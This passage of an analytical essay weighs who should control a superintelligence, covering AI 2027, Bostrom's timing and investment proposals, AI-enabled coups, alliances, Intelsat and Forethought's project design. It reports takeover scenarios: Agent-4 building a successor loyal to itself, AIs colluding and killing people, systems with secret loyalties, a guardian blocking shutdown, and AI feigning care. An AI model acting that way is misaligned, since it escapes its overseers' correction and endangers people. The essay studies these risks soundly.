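In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and makes itself indispensable. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that actually serves the AIs. America wins the race, but no human controls the AIs, which no longer need people by 2030 and kill them with biological weapons.

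In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and later shuts it down. Outside experts help build replacements whose reasoning people can read, and the government brings most American computing power into one project. China's AI is disloyal to China and makes a deal with the American system. People survive and become very rich, but the committee controls the most powerful AI in the world, and nobody elected it for that purpose. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they don't endorse many of the choices in this ending and that its technical assumptions are optimistic.

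In one ending people lose control, and in the other a small group gains it. The same committee determines which ending occurs, deciding in a crisis with incomplete evidence. Readers who prefer the slowdown ending could still reasonably object to who holds power at the end.

The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems and respond to one another's moves. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 on a similar game, Intelligence Rising, after 43 sessions over four years. They found that races destabilised the game, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold, and that weak cybersecurity could undo a leader's advantage. Their report describes recurring patterns that the organisers noticed, so it does not estimate how likely anyone is to end up in command.

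Such odds would mean little anyway, because players don't face the real consequences of starting a war, and the organisers decide how likely each move is to succeed. If the organisers believe that alignment is hard, more games will end with an AI in charge. A detailed story is also unlikely to come true in full. If it has 20 steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the whole story has only a 12% chance of happening. *AI 2027* has one clear leader, so it is a poor guide to a race among several companies that are almost level.

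Scenarios are better at exposing gaps in a plan, because whoever writes one has to show specific people meeting and voting. A strategist can say that America must control superintelligence first without saying who would give the orders.

### The price of delay

The main risk of caution discussed so far is that a rival might win. Caution could also lead to more deaths, as Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with serious heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, when refusing it is also dangerous.

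In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, so it increases life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times1400>40,$$

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would allow a risk of at most 33%. People may also care less about years in the distant future. Discounting them by 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. And someone who refuses a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once doesn't value 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom includes this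 kind of risk aversion in later models, which leads to longer waits.

Launch can also usually be delayed rather than ruled out forever. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people alive today would die during a year's delay. If the risk from launching is 20% and a year of safety work would cut it to 16%, waiting raises life expectancy from $0.8\times1400=1120$ years to about $0.975\times0.84\times1400\approx1147$. If the risk is already down to 5% and another year would cut it to 4%, waiting lowers life expectancy from 1,330 years to about 1,310. On these numbers, people should wait at first, then launch while the risk is still far higher than any regulator would accept for an aircraft.

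Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly and use it to help with the work. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. A longer pause makes sense if the initial risk is very high, or if ordinary medicine is about to make people live much longer. If people expected deaths from ageing to fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might be worth waiting 50 years for superintelligence.

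The calculation counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom says in the preface to the online version that he set aside the risk to humanity's long-term future, and that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. This omission matters because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. In 2003 he argued that, if those generations count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

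He also leaves out who controls the system, so every successful launch gives people the same long lives, whether a parliament or a dictator controls it. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the enmity is zero, and at zero enmity nobody has a reason to cut safety to win. The paper may therefore support building superintelligence fairly soon, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular company or country must build it first. Somebody who expected a dictator to use superintelligence to keep most people in misery for 1,400 years would get a very different result from the same formula.

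If a lead of a few months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks, the leading developer would lose its lead by taking the recommended pause for that long. It could pause safely only if it had a longer lead or its rivals agreed to pause too.

Bostrom lists several ways a badly designed pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries, or into secret military programmes that the rules exempt. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance suddenly when it ended. A pause that came too early might make people less willing to accept a later one when they needed it. And an authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project in the world would have a great deal of power, which it might not want to give up.

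## Arguments about who should be entrusted with control

People disagree about which person, company, state or other body should have the final say over a superintelligence, even assuming that developers can make it do what its holder says. Some think that no human should have the final say. Most people would care a great deal whether a parliament or a dictator controlled the system, and would also want to know what happens if the next prime minister decides to become a dictator.

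### What to ask of a holder

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try to avoid taking sides between political ideologies. They ask whether superintelligence would give people reason to care more or less than they do now about things such as economic equality. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives each reader a direction to move from their current position.

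A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the danger from a superintelligence project, so fairness requires that she share the benefits too. Sharing them would also become much cheaper. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. It would then matter most that whoever controlled the wealth was not completely selfish.

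Bostrom and colleagues think similar reasoning applies to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. So as long as nobody knows who will build superintelligence, nearly everyone has a reason to spread power widely. This argument has probably weakened since 2018, because the leaders of a few companies can now reasonably expect to be among the winners.

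They also want decision-makers to be wise, technically competent and fast, which may be easier to achieve with fewer people. They accept that preventing a catastrophe, such as the spread of a cheap doomsday weapon, might require one body with power over everyone else, which would be disastrous in the wrong hands.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could adopt it early by promising to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year. The promise would cost little when it was made, since hardly any company expects to earn that much. But because the principle concerns who benefits rather than who holds control, a king could sincerely accept it while keeping all the power himself.

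Tests for the holder are therefore necessary too. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws six from political theory and AI safety research, and treats failure on any one as enough to reject a proposal. His tests and the concerns of Bostrom and colleagues suggest five questions:

| Test | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can the holder understand the choices and decide in time? | A parliament debates for a year about an order it needed to give within a day |
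| Legitimacy | Do the people it rules have good reason to accept its right to decide? | A company wins a race and starts governing |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself to someone who can punish it? | A president classifies every order |
| Protection against abuse | Can anyone prevent it from harming people at will? | No court can block a kind monarch's orders |
| Replacement | Can people peacefully give control to someone else? | A government keeps postponing elections |

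Rost objects to rule by even a kind monarch who never harms anyone. The objection draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, however rarely that person uses it.

### A company

A company's main advantage is competence, because its engineers built the system and can respond to a fault within hours. It also has no army or prisons, so a court can fine it and customers can leave. People might be safer if the most powerful technology and the most powerful army are under separate control.

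This protection lasts only while the state is stronger. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries that recursive self-improvement could turn the leading company's short lead into a huge one. If capability doubles every four months, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.7 times as capable as its nearest rival. If capability doubled every week, the same lead would span 13 doublings and make the leader about 8,000 times as capable.

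The police and the army might then need the leading company's AI to defend themselves against that same AI. Cotra writes that if the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be full of foreign double agents. The company could also keep the system to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened the US military.

A government might step in before then. One of Cotra's readers thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch controlling what values the models have and when companies release them. A state can arrest a chief executive and seize a data centre, but it has to recognise the danger while it still has the stronger force.

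Cotra suggests two rules. Companies would have to offer every model they use internally to any buyer, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would verify that companies followed both rules. The first rule would stop a company from keeping a secret advantage, but it could also put dangerous models on the market. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, and under this rule it could have used the model internally only if it also sold it. The second rule would give the final say to the state, which makes and interprets the law.

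### A state

Democratic states are more legitimate and accountable than companies, and their leaders are easier to replace, because they have courts, a free press and elections. They have also controlled nuclear weapons for decades without using them to abolish elections. But the 96% of humanity who live outside the United States have no vote in American elections, and even within the country, the constitution works partly because people can refuse to help someone break it.

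In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and workers went on a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days. With AI systems that could run the ministries, the bank and the power stations, he might not have needed their cooperation.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Rulers have always been limited by their need for soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and loyal AI systems would remove that limit. By reducing the number of people involved, these systems would also make plots easier to hide. If a coup needs 300 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. With only ten people, the chance is about 90%.

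Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Much of this could be legal, and he could present it as an efficiency measure.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains its systems to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. An army then buys the systems without knowing whom they really obey, and the systems might pass the loyalty on to successors they help build.
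- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons. Everyone who might oppose them has only weaker AI.

As safeguards, they propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit the systems for secret loyalties, and protect the training process from tampering. They also propose that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems. They want governments to require that the AI systems they use follow the law, to buy from several suppliers, and to give legislatures and courts their own AI systems for overseeing the executive.

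Millions of people have cooperated with terrible rulers, so people are far from reliable at refusing bad orders. A machine that developers had successfully trained to refuse them might be more reliable, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But a system that refuses a president's orders is partly outside her control.

People could keep most of their control over a system that refused to help with a coup but still accepted shutdown or retraining, unlike the guardian, which prevented anyone from switching it off. A president planning a coup would then order the system retrained, so any change to it would have to require approval from several people in institutions she doesn't control.

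A coup plotter would also run the risk that his AI systems were not loyal to him. Once he had dismissed the people who might have checked them, he would have only the systems' own output as evidence of their loyalty. This ought to worry anyone thinking of staging a coup, though people who stage coups are probably not very cautious.

### An alliance

An alliance could require several governments to approve each important order. Suppose it has five members who decide independently, each with a 5% chance of supporting an abusive order and a 90% chance of supporting a good one.

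| Who must approve | Chance that an abusive order passes | Chance that a good order passes |
|---|---|---|
| One government alone | 5% | 90% |
| Any three of the five | About 0.1% | About 99% |
| All five | About 1 in 3 million | 59% |

A majority vote prevents more abuse than a single government does and blocks fewer good orders. Requiring everyone's agreement nearly eliminates abuse, but it blocks two good orders in five, which could be dangerous in an emergency. An alliance might reasonably use different rules for different decisions, such as letting any member stop the system but requiring a majority to restart it.

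Real allies don't decide independently, because they share enemies and intelligence and may rely on the same AI for advice. An order that harmed one of the five would probably meet resistance, but all five might approve an order that harmed only outsiders. Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits, but that would not give it a vote.

The members may not be equals either. Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, the United States keeps bombs in several European countries but holds the codes itself. If one member of an AI alliance had all the data centres, the others' votes might count only when it agreed with them. The members could reduce this danger by spreading the data centres among themselves, so that none could run the full system alone.

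### A world body

A world body has the best claim to legitimacy, because everyone would share the risk. If it controlled the only superintelligence project, it would also have no rivals to race against.

Representing everyone is difficult, though. If each country had one vote, Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people would count as much as India's 1.4 billion. If votes followed population, India and China would together have more than a third of the votes. Under either system, many of the delegates would represent people who had never been able to choose their own government.

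A world body that turned abusive would be worse than an abusive state. People sometimes escape from a tyrant, and other countries sometimes help them. If one body controlled the whole world's superintelligence, there might be nowhere to go and nobody strong enough to help.

The usual reply is to limit its mandate, for instance to preventing pandemics and checking that countries follow AI treaties. Rost describes how the limits could wear away once a superintelligent system was doing the work. National parliaments might see how well it handled pandemics and vote to put it in charge of hospitals too. In a financial crash it might act beyond its powers, and people would be too grateful to object. Even without a crisis, nobody can neatly separate energy policy from climate, trade or defence. Rost thinks better institutions could help with this, such as independent courts that enforce the limits.

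Speed is another difficulty, because countries usually take years or decades to agree on international rules, as Bostrom and colleagues observe. Bostrom's group would accept a slow-moving body if it could also slow AI development. A world body therefore needs some of its power before superintelligence exists.

### Everyone

Giving everyone a superintelligence would avoid having to choose one holder. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg promises each person a system that understands their goals and helps achieve them. By contrast, he says, others in the industry want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity on "a dole of its output". In an August 2026 essay on the same theme, according to Fortune (2026), he warned against concentrating control in a few companies, institutions or governments. The Week's *Meta* cites the Los Angeles Times' interpretation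 that he considers corporate control a bigger risk than rogue agents or mass unemployment.

The best argument for distributing control widely is that it works like a balance of power. Anyone who tried to dominate the world would face millions of people with similar systems, and one person's bad judgement couldn't determine everyone's future.

But if people only have accounts on Meta's computers, they can give the system instructions while Meta keeps final control, since it can change or restrict the system or close their accounts. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) predicted that personal superintelligence would stay closed to outsiders because it would depend on insights into users that only Meta has. It noted that Zuckerberg's promise to be careful about what Meta made open source was good for business as well as for safety.

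People would have much more control if they could download the system. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small downloadable model that can run on a personal computer. But nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy publicly online. If a superintelligence spread like that and turned out to be dangerous, nobody could halt every copy.

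Wide distribution also gives more people the chance to do something terrible. If *n* people have a system that could help them start a pandemic, and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each person with a superintelligent system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it to start a pandemic, the chance that at least one does is about 63% among a million people and 99.995% among ten million. A government with a 1% chance of abusing its power each year looks much safer, though its abuse might be permanent, while the world might recover from a pandemic. The comparison depends on how well people can defend themselves. Giving everyone a system looks attractive if each system can detect a new virus and design a vaccine within a day, but much worse if an attacker needs to succeed only once.

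Zuckerberg expects competing agents, institutions and laboratories to check one another. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future*, an analyst's critique, objects that competition is not a safety system, and that a large law firm could have a more capable agent than the person facing it in court. The firm would have an advantage even if both used the same model, because it could afford to run thousands of copies. The critique also calls for users to be able to move their data and their agent's accumulated knowledge to another provider. That would make them less dependent on Meta but wouldn't help with pandemics.

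Zuckerberg has made some concessions to caution. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* reports that Meta might give governments "intermediate training checkpoints", or partly trained versions of a model. Governments could use these to look for dangers while the model's release can still be prevented.

It may also become harder to say who counts as "everyone." Bostrom and colleagues imagine digital minds that have the right to vote and could win an election by copying themselves. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let whoever could afford the most copies win. One possible solution is for each copy to share its original's vote.

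### No human at all

If any human holder might abuse the power, perhaps no human should have it. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. In his simplest example, someone asks for box A because they want a diamond and think it is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so a helpful machine would give them box B.

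This would give people less reason to fight over who builds the machine, since the programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's. It would also leave room for moral progress, whereas a superintelligence that had permanently adopted the prevailing values of 1700 would still be enforcing slavery.

But somebody would have to decide whose wishes to include, how much wiser to imagine people being, and how much agreement to require. Conitzer's council on counterfactual ant preferences had the same difficulty. The answer would also be hard to check, because it describes what people would want if they were different. Yudkowsky considered letting one reviewer look at the expected result and veto it, which would still give one human the final say, at least once. He later called the whole proposal too complicated for the first system of this kind.

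In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, Friederich (2023) argues that AI systems that always tried to do what their operators wanted would create catastrophic risks because of the power they would give those operators. He tentatively suggests that liberal democracies develop AI over generations into something that respects human rights and fits in with democratic institutions without being anyone's servant.

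A power-hungry president couldn't simply order such a system to help her, but nobody else could simply order it to stop if it turned out to have bad aims. Friederich's proposal has a better answer than Yudkowsky's to the question of who decides that it has worked, because several generations of citizens could judge the system as it developed. They would need the power to change or stop it throughout that time, and to keep anyone in a hurry from finishing first. Symbiosis would therefore have to begin with a long period of human control.

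Geoffrey Hinton suggested at a conference in August 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He said a baby's control of its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same event, disagreed and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

Hinton's proposal for a superintelligence that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby is more convincing as a way for people to survive than as a way for them to stay in charge. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't choose which country they live in. A good mother also prepares her child to manage without her, whereas humanity might remain dependent forever. Hinton could fairly reply that his first concern is survival, and that a caring superintelligence would be far better than an indifferent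 one.

Hinton acknowledged that he didn't know how to build an instinct to care into an AI system. It would also be hard to know whether an attempt had worked, because a system that only pretended to care could behave for years just like one that did. The company that trained the system would probably be the one to announce success.

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* points out a difficulty with all three proposals, which is that a small group of people decides how to train the AI even if the AI ends up in control. The essay suggests laws that would make the training public and require developers to steer the AI towards valuing liberal democracy. The AI would also have to reject later attempts to change that value, which would make any mistake in the training very hard to correct. Who runs the training, and who can check their work, would therefore matter even more if humans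 were no longer in command.

### A rule that citizens cannot understand

Rost asks whether the minister's opaque system could legitimately rule the whole country if everyone became healthier and richer under it but no citizen understood the reasons for its decisions. According to the philosopher John Rawls, political power is legitimate only if those who exercise it can justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens would have to understand those reasons in order to accept them.

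Rost separates two causes of this problem. Reasoning is *opaque* if people can't see it, which better tools might fix, and *incomprehensible* if people could see all of it and still not follow it. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. The company that made it kept its workings secret, so the court required warnings and didn't let the scores determine sentences. COMPAS was only opaque, because an expert could have explained it if the company had disclosed how it worked. A superintelligence might be incomprehensible, especially if its advantage comes from reasoning that no human can do.

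People accept some authority without following its reasoning. A patient can trust a surgeon with an excellent record, and the philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost considers this the most promising defence of such authority, but it requires people to judge the record for themselves. A superintelligence could influence the statistics used to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether they still measured what people cared about. Even a good record would not justify its authority, because, as the philosopher David Estlund points out, knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule.

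Rost also expects several checks on a superintelligence to fail together if people can't understand it, because they need that understanding to follow its explanations, question it usefully or know when to replace it. When a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one.

One objection is that Rost took his tests from democratic theory, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the tests aren't rigged, since existing institutions get mixed results. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. This reply is only partly convincing, because mixed results for human institutions don't show that a superhuman one could pass. Rost partly accepts this when he says that legitimacy and freedom from domination may need new theory rather than better institutions.

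The same problem could arise if a human held control. An elected president has the right to sign orders she can't understand, but she can't give voters the reasons for them. Rost suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can judge the results. The energy minister's order to end the power shortage would meet that condition.

A referendum might not help much in deciding who should control a superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that can talk almost anyone into almost anything, and conclude that people's consent would prove very little if such an AI existed. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. Whoever supplied the advisers would then have considerable power over the vote.

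### The power that companies already have

Some critics think that focusing on who should control a future superintelligence helps the companies that are powerful now. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that AI executives present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and very few decision-makers. He writes that governments set up task forces on hypothetical systems while neglecting Amazon warehouse workers whose movements algorithms already monitor. A blog post about Zuckerberg's essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that he rejects his rivals' pessimism but keeps their assumption that superintelligence is near and could seize control, changing only "who gets to save humanity".

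O'Sullivan is right that such warnings can be useful to the companies, but that doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio would sign a call to prohibit superintelligence, since a prohibition would cost those companies a great deal of money. One of his main examples of misplaced regulation, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, was also out of date, because Trump had revoked it almost a year before the essay appeared. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that advanced AI systems can cause harm well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

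Governments can also work on both problems, and some of the remedies are the same. Independent audits and a right to challenge automated decisions would help warehouse workers now and might restrain whoever controls a superintelligence later. A worker who can't find out why an algorithm cut her break, or get the decision reversed, is already subject to an unaccountable authority.

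## Proposed institutions and the precedents they rely on

People who design institutions for superintelligence have to decide who gives the system orders, who can halt it, who shares the gains, and how people can replace whoever controls it.

Most proposals for controlling superintelligence start from an institution that exists or once did. These precedents are useful because officials had to make them work in practice, but they governed things like satellites and uranium mines, whereas a superintelligence might have aims of its own.

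### Shares in the company that builds it

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and be open to investors from every country. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. The present arrangement is fairly close to this. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, and the business magazine Inc. Russia relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public. Bostrom intends the model for the years before full superintelligence and expects people to need something else after that.

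In Bostrom's most detailed example, a single American firm called AGI Corp sells three classes of share. Every share earns the same profit, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone can buy class A. Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules, with some class C shares going to the founders. If the company issues 900,000 class A shares, 99,000 class B and 1,000 class C, class A owners get 90% of the profits and 31% of the votes, while class C owners get 0.1% of the profits and 35% of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrations, and he would like both money and votes to spread widely, but a country could own much of AGI Corp and still have little say in what the company's system does.

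The company's managers would give the orders, but the host government could block a product, stop development until the company met a safety standard, or station officials inside the company. If progress is very fast, Bostrom expects written rules to lag behind, so a lot would depend on the judgement of a few people in key positions, as it does on the judgement of commanders in a war.

Foreign investors would need protection from the host government. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and a shared kill switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while at least four messages kept arriving. Stopping the company would therefore take six countries withholding their messages. The switch is meant to stop a government from stealing the company, though the six could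 also use it if the system became dangerous. Cryptography prevents anyone from forging a message, but it does not prevent an engineer with access to the building from replacing the part that checks the messages.

Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. If all Americans owned equal shares of a project and nobody else owned any, its global Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for company shares. Taxes on the profits would widen the difference. The difference is still small, and the comparison leaves out that citizens can vote in elections without buying shares.

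*Open Global Investment* (Algon 2025) collects criticisms of the model and Bostrom's replies. Some critics doubt that governments would respect the investors' property. China limits foreign investment and has a lot of control over its own firms, and even an American promise might not be credible. Bostrom answers that this affects whether the model would be adopted but does not make it less desirable. He adds that investors still want American bonds, so they evidently expect the country to keep its financial promises. But defaulting on its bonds would do the United States much more harm than good, whereas the gains from seizing a superintelligence might outweigh any retaliation by its creditors.

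Other critics object that the model does nothing about rogue AI or misuse and does not lead towards a pause. Bostrom replies that governments can add rules to address most of these problems, but that a pause would need a different proposal. Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, complains that company leaders and early investors would get rich by increasing the danger to everyone else. Bostrom thinks it might be wrong to punish people financially for responding to the incentives they faced, and prefers praise and blame. He would accept higher taxes, though not rates near 100%. His answer is reasonable for past investments, but a new institution could change the incentives for future ones.

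Algon also compares the model with rival models, partly on the site's own judgement, and rates the one-company version "low" for concentrating power. That rating is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's example, in which the government holds back AGI Corp's competitors and lets the company buy them. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

### A national project

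In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, because he could not believe that it would let a start-up build superintelligence. He expected the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The AI laboratories and cloud companies would form a joint venture with the government, and the national security state would in effect run it.

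In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The programme would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and top priority for their supplies. Companies still owned the leading American systems in December 2026, so Aschenbrenner's forecast had not yet come true, though it has up to two years left.

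A government can go a long way towards such a project without buying any companies. Bostrom describes how the US government already controls its defence contractors. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its own employees in their factories and can make them fill its orders first. An AI company could become part of a national project through a series of contracts, without Congress voting on whether to create one.

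The Manhattan Project is a good precedent for speed, since the army took over the work in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. It is a worse precedent for oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn its purpose until Roosevelt died and he became president.

The Manhattan Project also continued after its original reason had disappeared. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but only one scientist, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos for that reason. A national AI project that began as a race with China might be just as hard to stop if China dropped out.

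America's partners fared badly as well. Britain contributed scientists and early research, and in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. Most members of Congress had never heard of the agreement when Congress passed a law in 1946 that cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with Britain. An ally that helped build an American superintelligence in return for a secret promise would take the same risk.

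The Manhattan Project is more encouraging as a precedent for replacing the holder. At the start of 1947, the army handed the project over to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. But a superintelligence could advise its holder on how to stay in control, which the bomb could not do for General Leslie Groves, who had run the project.

### One Western project or several

In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects into one. They looked mainly at racing, security and the concentration of power.

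Merging the Western companies into a single state-backed project would end the race among them, which might leave more time for safety work. It might also worsen the race with China, which would have more reason to fear such a project than several companies selling chatbots. The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer points of entry to protect and more help from intelligence agencies, but it would be a more attractive target, and governments could also help secure several separate companies.

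The effect of a merger on power is much clearer. Several projects can check one another, and a government that depends on several suppliers finds it harder to use AI against its own citizens. Merging the projects would remove those checks and give whoever controls the army control of the best AI as well. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that a single project would be worse overall, mainly for this reason.

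Their conclusion depends on how dangerous the race is. Someone who agrees with Aguirre that a rushed developer will almost certainly lose control should care more about ending the race than about who wins it. But merging several projects later would be easier than splitting up a single project that had acquired all the chips and the support of the army, which is a reason to wait before merging them if the choice looks close.

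### Intelsat

Putting several governments in charge of one project would pool their resources without giving a single state sole control. Forethought, a research organisation, prefers Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, as the historical model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how Intelsat worked.

In the early 1960s the United States was ahead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. It chose to share one to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members paid for the system, earned a return and had access to the technology. Their votes depended on their expected use of the satellites, judged by their international telephone traffic. Calls within the United States also counted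 if they went far enough, such as to Hawaii, which increased the American share.

The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But on 14 kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

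To get this favourable deal quickly, the United States had agreed to negotiate a permanent one later. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the satellites. The American company that had managed the satellites also had to hand them over to Intelsat. The Soviet Union set up a rival network in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after competition had pushed down its prices and the Cold War had ended.

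A country with a big technological lead once accepted limits on its control and later gave up its majority without resistance, which is about the best precedent one could hope for. But a satellite network is useful only if other countries allow ground stations, and it becomes more valuable as more of them join. A superintelligence might not need anyone's permission. The United States does, however, depend on allies to make its AI chips. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones.

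### A vote under Forethought's proposal

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat to AI. The proposal is unfinished, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. China would not be a founder but could join, and the proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier.

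Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but hopes it would give the project a big enough lead to stop for a few months when it needed to. People who think nobody will be able to control the resulting AGI would consider this a terrible trade-off.

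The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, including non-members that agreed not to train frontier models. Half of that 10% would be divided equally between countries and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale. A country that refused to stop training frontier models would get no shares and lose all AI-related trade with the members.

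Votes follow shares. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the system or when to deploy it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. Suppose the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, worth just under 1.9 votes each, and the members are deciding whether to deploy a new model:

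| Who votes for deployment | Founders in favour | Votes out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 1 | 52 | Fails |
| The five countries that share intelligence | 5 | 59.5 | Fails on both counts |
| Those five and Japan | 6 | 61.4 | Fails, because it needs 66.7 votes |
| Those six and later members with 6 votes | 6 | 67.4 | Passes |
| All nine founders, with every other country against | 9 | 67 | Passes, just |
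| Everyone except the United States | 8 | 48 | Fails |

The United States can therefore block anything, and any four of the other founders can block a major decision.

The United States could win a two-thirds vote by itself, depending on how the rules count shares that carry no votes. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes either, only 67 votes would be left, and the United States would have 78% of them. The founders' rule would still restrain the United States, but Forethought's draft treaty omits that rule and requires only two thirds of the votes.

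Several technical measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Cryptographers have known how to split a secret this way since the 1970s. But a model normally has to be unlocked to run, so the method protects a stored copy much better than one that is already running.

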